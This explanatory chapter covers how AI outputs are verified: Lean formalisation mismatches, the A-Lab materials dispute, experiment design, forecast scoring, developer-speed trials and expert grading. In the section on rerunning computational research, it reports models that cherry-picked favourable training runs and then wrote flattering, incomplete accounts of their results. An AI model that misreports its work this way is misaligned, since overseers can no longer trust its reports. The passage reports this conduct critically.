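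As systems improve, a growing share of a judge's rejections will be mistakes, even if the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's compiled statements are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are correct, but if 1% are unfaithful, only 8% of the rejections are correct. The same arithmetic makes a passing test suite less trustworthy when correct programs are rare. Nobody checked the newer models' accepted translations, so the study does not give their true error rate.

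### The Lean code in OpenAI's release

A mismatch matters more when the theorem is new, because readers have no earlier proof to rely on. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the papers on computer science and related fields, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A reader might infer that the results with Lean code are safe.

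Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result. However, the fact that the code compiles shows only that the corollary is true, so a reader must still check the argument for the conjecture.

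Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. His impression is that OpenAI published the papers while some of the formal proofs were unfinished.

The remaining theorems also needed checking. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The following week, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) said that many of the pairs of informal and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". In November, Buzzard said that people had still not done the checks systematically for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect the papers to fail them.

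How long such a check takes depends mostly on the definitions. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. By contrast, Mathlib lacks several concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. According to Buzzard, a proposed Lean version relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

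Buzzard's most extreme example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The formal statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. He says the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

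A successful proof is reasonable evidence against some mistakes. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, since a list that admits too many groups makes the theorem easier to prove. For an open conjecture, a successful proof is even less reassuring, because nobody knows beforehand that the intended statement is true.

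### What automatic checks can catch

A search for counterexamples would immediately show that Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem is false, because the first value to try is zero. The counterexample checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. It can show that a statement is false, but not that a true statement is too weak. In 2025 Aristotle proved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124 than Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the error in the formal statement until the proof turned out to be trivial. A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

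A counterexample to a formal statement doesn't always mean the translation is unfaithful. Nine of the textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues used were false as printed, and a faithful translation of a false claim is also false. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired three of them by adding the missing conditions. GPT-5.2 rejected these repairs and gave GPT-6 Astra's literal translations full marks, but in a fourth case it preferred the repair. Before judging such a translation, an evaluator has to decide whether the system should preserve what the author wrote or what the author probably meant.

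Another approach is to obtain two formal versions and have Lean prove that each implies the other. However, any two provable theorems imply each other, even ones as unrelated as Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2, because one can prove the second while ignoring the first. Zhang and colleagues therefore require each proof to use the statement it starts from. Their method confirmed 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations as equivalent. The other 70 may also be equivalent, since the proof search was limited.

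A successful comparison shows only that the two versions agree. If the same model wrote both, they may share a misreading, just as two programs by the same model can. A comparison is more useful when a person has already vetted one version.

In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) test a formal statement by its consequences. A model reads the ordinary-language claim and writes statements that should follow from it, and others that would follow only from a distorted version, such as one missing a hypothesis. The system translates these into Lean and tries to derive each from the formal statement, with a limit of 30 seconds. Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem would fail this kind of test because it implies that 0³ + 0³ is not 0³.

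On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3% for a model judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. However, it relies on a model to interpret the original claim and translate its consequences, so it can repeat the misinterpretation it is meant to detect. Here too, if a test statement is already a theorem, Lean may prove it without using the formal statement. Mohammad and Sheikh also describe a kind of error that their test can't detect, where the translation follows a different notational convention but every consequence is the same.

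A model judge can compare the Lean code directly with the original wording. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six types of fault in 92 problems. It found 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. That is good enough for human reviewers to use its reports to decide where to look first.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first error in an ordinary-language proof by translating suspicious steps into Lean. It uses Lean's result only if a model rates the translation as faithful. On 350 Olympiad-style problems, it identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 judging the proofs directly.

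Someone still has to compare the counterexamples, second translations and derived consequences with what the original author meant. These checks make the comparison easier. For example, it is easier to see that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³ is false than to remember, while reading a definition, that Lean's natural numbers start at zero. Lean has also exposed faulty statements that human reviewers had accepted, so reading benefits from automatic checks too. The best protection may be to build statements from definitions that many people have already read and used, as OpenAI's nine-line statement does with Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

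### Proofs about software

Programmers can also write a formal specification of what a program must do and use a proof assistant to prove that the code meets it for every possible input. The specification can still be wrong or incomplete.

Suppose a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof assistant will accept a proof of this. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even then, a program that takes a year to sort a thousand names would satisfy the specification, because there is no limit on running time.

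Developers of large systems have run into this problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite industrial studies in which a substantial share of the faults found during proof attempts were in the specification. They give the example of seL4, a small, formally verified operating-system core whose developers had to revise the specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended. Attempting a proof helps find such faults, because a proof often fails when the code and the specification disagree. But if both contain the same misunderstanding, the proof can still succeed.

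A specification can also say exactly what its author meant and still not meet the user's need. In the accounting example from the start, a programmer could specify that the software changes 30 February to the last day of the month, and prove that it always does. The proof would be valid even if the business needed the software to reject the date so that a clerk could correct the invoice. Software users often discover what they need only after using the program for a while, whereas a mathematician who asks for a proof of a conjecture has usually settled the claim in advance.

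## Experiment: checking claims about the world by measurement

People have to observe real kidneys to find out whether blocking a certain protein slows kidney disease. A proof can't show this, because it starts from premises, and only observation can show whether those premises describe real kidneys. The same is true of claims that a compound can be made, that an event will happen by June, or that a tool saves its users time.

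Even a calculation without mistakes can be wrong about nature. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LaMnO₃, an oxide of lanthanum and manganese. The standard method for computing the energy of crystals predicts that this oxide is highly unstable, yet many chemists have made it.

### From a prediction to a verdict

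Suppose a model proposes that blocking a protein will reduce scarring in kidney tissue. Before the experiment, researchers write down what they will measure, when, and how large a change would support the claim. Without this step, they could measure 20 unrelated things and report whichever changed. If each has a 5% chance of appearing to change by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

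The researchers also need a control, a comparison group that differs only in the thing under test. Some tissue samples get the drug, and others get only the liquid it is dissolved in. If all the treated samples sit on the warmer side of the incubator, heat could explain the difference, so the researchers assign positions at random. They may also treat a third group with a drug already known to reduce scarring. If that "positive control" has no effect either, the experiment probably could not have detected a benefit, so the negative result is only weak evidence against the new drug.

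Researchers usually measure a stand-in for what they care about. To test a drug against scarring, for example, they might measure a dye that binds to collagen, the main protein in scars. The drug could interfere with the dye, making scarring seem to shrink. Even if the reading is right, less collagen in a dish does not guarantee slower disease in a patient.

The analysis turns the readings into an estimated effect with a range of uncertainty. The estimate can be misleading if the researchers discard awkward samples after seeing the results. Another common mistake is to treat ten readings from one piece of tissue as if they came from ten independent pieces, which makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

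Finally, someone repeats the experiment with new tissue, preferably in another laboratory. Suppose one proposal in ten is true, and the experiment supports 80% of true proposals and 5% of false ones. Then 64% of the supported proposals are true, by the formula used earlier for test suites. Among those that a second, independent experiment also supports, the share rises to 97%. But if a faulty batch of dye caused the first result and the second laboratory uses the same batch, the repetition adds almost no evidence.

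One AI-proposed treatment has gone through the early part of this process. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its AI system Robin had suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The drug was expected to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. People did the laboratory work, and Robin analysed the data. Treated cells took up more material than untreated cells. That supports a claim about cells in a dish, but only a trial in patients could show that ripasudil preserves sight.

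### The A-Lab dispute

Researchers sometimes agree on what an instrument recorded but not on what it means. The best-known recent case concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. In an article first published in November 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

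The targets came from databases of computed crystals. Each was predicted to be stable or nearly so, meaning no mixture of other compounds of the same elements would have much lower energy. Models trained on published recipes proposed starting powders and temperatures. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. Software inferred which compounds the product contained. If the target made up half the product or less, an algorithm chose another recipe.

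The dispute is about the software's decision. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each compound produces a pattern of peaks. To identify a powder, chemists use Rietveld refinement, in which they adjust a proposed structure, or a mixture of several, until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match is not conclusive, since different structures can have nearly identical patterns.

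In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, published a critique titled *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined the 41 compounds, plus two that the A-Lab team had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new. In their view, the software had misidentified most of the products, and the few it had identified correctly were already known.

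Their main objection concerned disorder, in which two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random, as sodium and potassium do in a solid mixture of their chlorides. Real crystals can be disordered, but every element in the computed crystals has its own positions. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The ordered version of a compound often produces extra peaks, so anyone who claims to have made it needs to show those peaks.

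Leeman and colleagues also criticised the test's logic. The A-Lab's software checked whether the target could explain the pattern. A chemist should also check whether known compounds, including leftover starting powders, could explain it equally well. If they can, there is no reason to conclude that anything new has formed.

Szymanski and colleagues responded with an *Author Correction*. They acknowledged that readers could misinterpret "novel", which they had used to mean new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science, and they replaced it with "inorganic" in the article's title. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They then reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. This confirmed 36 of the successes and left four inconclusive.

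In the correction, the A-Lab team largely concedes the critics' point about novelty. Whether the A-Lab made its targets is still in dispute. According to the corrected article, the pattern for each of the 36 cannot be fitted satisfactorily without including the target. Leeman and colleagues had found that many of the patterns fitted known compounds better.

Part of this conflict comes from the definition of success. The A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, even if chemists made that material decades ago. When X-rays cannot distinguish two candidates, Leeman and colleagues recommend other techniques. Chemists can also measure which elements a sample contains and in what proportions, though for a powder of several compounds this gives only the average composition.

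### Thirty-four more predictions

A newer experiment shows how much the definition matters. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large databases lists as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, reheated some samples for a week at 1000 °C, and compared each X-ray pattern with models of ordered and disordered structures.

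For one target, Hf₂MoIr, the predicted structure had molybdenum and iridium in separate positions. That arrangement would produce a peak at 23.6°. The measured X-ray pattern has no such peak, so the two elements must be mixed. The same method could not show whether the elements were mixed in a compound of iron and cobalt, because iron has 26 electrons and cobalt has 27, and elements that close together look almost the same to X-ray measurement.

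The same 34 results give very different success rates, depending on what counts:

| What counts as a success | Targets | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted ordered structure formed, and nobody had reported the compound or its structure type in that system | 3 | 9% |
| The predicted ordered structure formed, whether or not it was known | 6 | 18% |
| The predicted structure or a disordered relative of it formed | 16 | 47% |

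The last row roughly follows the A-Lab's rule, but the two laboratories' rates are not directly comparable because the laboratories used different kinds of compound and different methods. In the earlier studies that Di Gianluca and colleagues review, successes range from none of 15 targets to 15 of 16. The most successful study drew its targets from a single, well-understood chemical family.

Checking whether a compound is new requires a literature search as well as a measurement. Three of the 34 targets had been made before, although the databases had not all marked them as known. The same problem affected MatterGen, Microsoft's generative model for materials. Its developers demonstrated it with a tantalum–chromium oxide, which a laboratory made in disordered form. Juelsholt showed in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that this compound was not new. According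 to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had first made it in 1971.

Some benchmarks count a material as "discovered" before anyone has made it. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether language models can find heat-conducting insulators for computer chips, and checks their proposals by calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged four computational discoveries per run, but only one of its materials had a plausible route to synthesis, and the other six models had none. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic laboratories, recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a material that someone made, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

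### Proposals that nobody tests

Experiments are expensive, so laboratories usually test only the proposals that a model ranks highest. These tests can identify false accepts, which are highly ranked proposals that fail, but not false rejects, which are good proposals that the model ranked too low for anyone to try.

Suppose a model ranks 1,000 possible compounds, a laboratory tries to make the top 30, and 12 of them form. These results don't show what share of all the compounds that would form were in the top 30, because the laboratory didn't try the other 970. If 2% of those, about 19, would also have formed, the top 30 contained only 39% of the total. If just one would have formed, the top 30 contained 92%.

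The remedy is to test a random sample of the low-ranked proposals too, but this takes many experiments when successes are rare. If the laboratory tried 100 of the 970 and none formed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean about 29 missed compounds.

There is some direct evidence that stability rankings reject structures that exist. For two of their targets, YCoSi and YCoSi₃, Di Gianluca and colleagues obtained a structure that the database ranked as less stable than the predicted one. The energy differences were small, at 0.032 and 0.008 electronvolts per atom. Anyone who looked only for the top-ranked structure would have recorded two failures and missed the first known structure of YCoSi₃.

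Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between a target's predicted stability and whether the A-Lab made it. But every target had already passed a strict stability filter, so this result does not show how the rejected compounds would have fared or that the ranking hardly matters.

An experiment can reject a good proposal. The A-Lab heated its samples for only four hours at a time and could not regrind them between heatings. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. A failed attempt therefore shows only that one recipe did not work. Only 30% of the 353 recipes the A-Lab tried produced their target, though it eventually made most of the targets. To conclude that a compound cannot be made, chemists would also have to rule out the recipes nobody has tried.

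### Rerunning computational research

In machine-learning research, an experiment is usually a program that trains a model and measures its score. Others can rerun the program without a laboratory, so they can check a claimed improvement without relying on a reviewer's opinion of the write-up. But training involves random choices, so two runs of the same program rarely end with the same score.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), no internet access, and instructions to beat a strong existing method.

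On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the changes that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the favourable results. If chance makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention that Sol had done the same. Both write-ups also described the models' methods in detail without making clear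 that the methods had little effect or drew on existing work.

Anyone can detect this kind of selection by retraining the winning version from scratch and reporting only the new score. A real improvement should mostly remain, while one produced by luck should disappear.

As something like a positive control, Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and separately gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None matched the original result. The low scores in the main test therefore can't be attributed to a failure to invent alone, because the models also struggled to implement an idea that had already been worked out. The test covers only one invention, and models may do better or worse on others.

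A second study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), found models much closer to human researchers on the narrower task of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model under test described an experiment in words, and a second AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the result. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the coding agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. This kept differences in programming skill out of the comparison.

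The study had eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and allowed 40 hours of GPU time for each attempt. Participants saw their scores on one dataset, but the final result came from a second dataset that they never saw. The study's main measure is computing efficiency. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best of at least two expert attempts per task. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

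The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

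One version of the set-up kept Claude Opus 5.0 thinking while its experiments ran. The model often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions for stopping a run beforehand. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one. This is weak evidence for the value of advance predictions, because the confidence interval includes the possibility of no improvement and the extra thinking could have helped in other ways.

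In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.608, where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much error was unavoidable. They found that even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.211, because training is partly random. The models' error was about halfway between these two figures.

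The results of TasteVal and Epoch's test are compatible. TasteVal's tasks come with a fast and reliable score, and a model can do well by combining known techniques. A model reviewer classified 540 of the submitted solutions and found none with a component new to the literature. Epoch's task required a new method, and the models also had to write the code. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although a difference that size could be chance with so few tasks.

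### Scoring forecasts

A forecast is fixed in advance and checked against what happens. If a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass by June, a grader has to wait until June to compare that number with the outcome.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast that a bill will pass scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bill passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

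The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance is 70%, the expected score of a forecast p is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score, 0.21, by forecasting 70%. A forecaster who exaggerates and says 100% can expect to score 0.30. Even the best forecaster can't expect to score below 0.21, because the event is uncertain.

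A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose the true chance is always 70%, and one model forecasts 70% while another forecasts 60%. The better model's expected advantage is only 0.01 per question, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09. Roughly 340 independent questions are needed for the expected advantage to be twice its standard error. Questions about the same election or the same stock market are not independent, so a benchmark built on them needs more questions.

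If a forecasting benchmark asks about past events, a model may have read the answers in training, so live benchmarks ask about events that have not happened yet. Each question also needs a rule for deciding the outcome. The answer to "Will the ceasefire hold?" is much more open to dispute than the answer to a question about a published inflation figure.

ForecastBench, a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent forecasting records. In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute used a linear extrapolation to estimate that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models much stronger than GPT-4.5 have appeared since then, so the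 gap may already have closed.

### Does the output help its user?

A patch or a piece of advice can be correct and still waste its user's time. To find out whether AI help makes people faster, researchers need to know how long the same work would have taken without it. Nobody can observe both times for one task, so researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. The two groups of tasks should then be equally hard on average.

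In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), so the developers' own impressions were a poor substitute for a control group.

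That result applies to early-2025 tools and developers who already knew their code very well. METR began a larger trial later that year and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits an estimated 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR did not trust these estimates, because some developers had declined to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. Random assignment still allowed a fair comparison among the submitted tasks, but the tasks where AI helped most were probably missing. METR concluded that the real speed-up was likely larger than its estimates and that it would have to redesign the experiment.

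## Expert review: what specialists can and cannot settle

A senior partner reviews a law firm's memo on a non-compete clause because the firm can't run it like a program, and the client has to act long before a court could test the advice. She may object that the memo misstates a ruling, that it ignores the client's plan to move abroad, or that it is twice as long as it should be. Anyone can check the first objection by looking up the ruling. Judging the second takes someone who knows what the client needs. Another partner could disagree about the length without either of them being mistaken.

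An expert reviewing an output may report a fact, which the expert can get wrong, or apply a standard that exists only in the judgement of people who do the work. Evaluators ask experts about correctness when no easier check exists. They also ask whether an output is useful, suits its purpose or, in research, matters. Tests and proofs rarely address those questions, so maintainers of open-source projects can reject patches that passed every test.

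### How GDPval compares models with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product the professional delivered, such as a report or slides. The average task takes a professional seven hours. The published results cover 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

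Other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabeled products. Graders need to know the occupation because an outsider may notice only the surface, such as whether a budget looks tidy. Removing the labels keeps a grader's opinion of AI out of the verdict, but OpenAI only partly achieved this because its own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An evaluator can check how well blinding worked by asking graders to guess which product came from a model.

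Ranking helps when graders differ in strictness. One accountant may give a budget 6 out of 10 and another may give it 8, but both can say which of two budgets they would rather use. However, a ranking is only relative. If the professional's budget contains a serious error and the model's contains a slightly smaller one, the model's budget ranks higher even though nobody should use either.

In GDPval, each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Repeating the attempts shows how much a model's work varies, and using several graders shows how much their opinions vary. GDPval combines all the comparisons into a win rate. Evaluators who need a single verdict on each item can take a majority vote or have the reviewers discuss their reasons. Harvard FAS reports that anonymous referees met for two days in the second round of First Proof, a test of AI-written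 mathematical proofs. During discussion, a referee who has found an error can show it to the others. A confident referee can also sway the others, so it is safer to record individual verdicts first.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models OpenAI tested in 2025, with graders rating 47.6% of its outputs as good as or better than the professional's. Today's models are much stronger, but the graders' reasons are still useful. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did well on accuracy. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and its layout raised its win rate by five percentage points. A win rate therefore combines correctness and presentation, so anyone who wants to know how often a spreadsheet's figures are right has to ask graders that separately.

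GDPval also makes the work easier by including the full context with each request, whereas professionals often have to find out what a client wants before they start. OpenAI found that models did worse when the prompt gave them less context.

### Agreement beyond chance

GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Whether that is good depends on how often they would have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

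kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Scott's π, which Chandak and colleagues used for model graders, has the same form and equals kappa when both reviewers pass the same share of items.

Suppose two partners each read the same 200 memos. Each passes 160 of them, or 80%, and they agree on 170, or 85%. If each had passed 80% at random, both would pass a memo 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. Of the 170 memos they agreed on, both passed 145. Of the 40 memos that the first partner failed, the second failed only 25.

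The same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if each partner had passed half the memos. When almost every item gets the same verdict, kappa can be low even though reviewers seldom disagree, so reports should include the raw agreement and the pass rates alongside it.

GDPval's kappa depends on how often graders called a tie. If they had always picked a winner, and each side had won half the time, 71% agreement would give a kappa of 0.42. OpenAI also trained a model to grade in the experts' place. It agreed with them 66% of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.32 on the same assumptions. The model's agreement with experts, beyond what chance would produce, would then be about a quarter lower than the experts' agreement with each other.

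Grading errors also distort the win rate. Suppose one product really is better each time and graders err independently. If two graders agree 71% of the time, each picks the better product about 82% of the time, and a majority of three picks it about 92% of the time. A model whose work is better on 90% of tasks would then win only 76% of individual comparisons, because the errors turn more wins into losses than losses into wins. The win rate of a model close to 50% would hardly change.

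### Why reviewers disagree

A low kappa can mean that reviewers were careless, that the question was vague, or that they value different things. An evaluator can detect carelessness by giving a reviewer the same memo again some weeks later, since a careful reviewer should mostly repeat the verdict. If partners disagree about whether a memo is "good" but agree once they rate its legal accuracy and clarity separately, the question was too vague. When careful reviewers still disagree about a clear question, adding more reviewers will show how opinion divides but will not produce a right answer. An average score can hide this disagreement, because a memo that scores 9 and 3 has the same average as one that scores 6 twice.

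In 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested its own reviewers by sending a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling either committee (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement, so kappa was about 0.34.

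The committees agreed mostly about which papers to reject. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. They agreed even less about the best papers. One set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other set chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

The organisers later showed both sets of reviews to the people who had overseen the disputed papers. In 48% of the replies, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes were about how much a contribution was worth, while in others one committee had missed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

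The experiment may exaggerate the disagreement a little, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who seemed more favourable. But better reviewing could remove only part of the disagreement. Co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, and few people know a paper better than its authors. Cortes and Lawrence ran an earlier version of the experiment on about 170 papers in 2014. Their 2021 paper revisiting it, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, attributes about half the variation in recommendations to subjective opinion, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues.

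### When the experts' answers are wrong

Experts also make mistakes about matters of fact. Specialists wrote the questions and answers for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, which built the drug-finding system Robin, estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. A model that answered one of those questions correctly would have been marked wrong. FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

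*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, caught such errors because a model's output contradicted them. It contains 50 problems with unpublished answers, collected from theoretical physicists. A leading specialist could typically solve one in about a day or less. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. The solver must find the original paper, rework its equations and write a program to solve them. Nearly all the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a grader can compare the solver's answer directly with the contributor's.

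Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first solved nearly 90% of the problems. To find out where Astra had gone wrong, the team gave it the human solutions. The Chinese science outlet 果壳 reports in *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) that Astra defended its answers and pointed out subtle errors in several of the human ones. The experts rechecked and corrected their solutions. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, which suggests that four or five of the original solutions had been wrong.

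This method finds an error only when the model's answer differs from the contributor's. If Astra and a contributor made the same mistake, nobody had a reason to recheck the answer. Two independent calculations would seldom produce the same wrong number, but some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the calculations were not always independent. Rechecking a random sample of the answers on which Astra and the contributors agreed would give some idea of how many errors remain.

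Even a perfect answer key would check only the result. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that matching numbers do not show that an analytical argument is valid. Physicists also have to choose questions worth answering. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, AI agents that propose new problems focus too much on details that people may find uninteresting, though they stress that they cannot quantify this impression.

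### Grading research that has no answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who had recently spent months on the question they were judging. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU credit to write its own paper on the same question. It could not look up the original findings. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

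They rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data has met data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example". The agent had supplied code to reproduce all its results, but rerunning it would not have revealed the problem, because the conclusion went far beyond the experiments.

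The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some were co-authors of the study. These biases could easily decide whether a borderline paper is accepted, but they don't explain the unsupported conclusion, which other specialists can assess. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar weaknesses. Two questions are a very small sample, and newer models may do better.

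The agents also had access to AI reviewers. One saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but listed the fatal ones among numerous minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the research.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that these rejections don't show whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Kappa can't reveal the difference, because if both reviewers reject every item, chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides by zero. A proper test of the AI reviewer would have to include some good papers.

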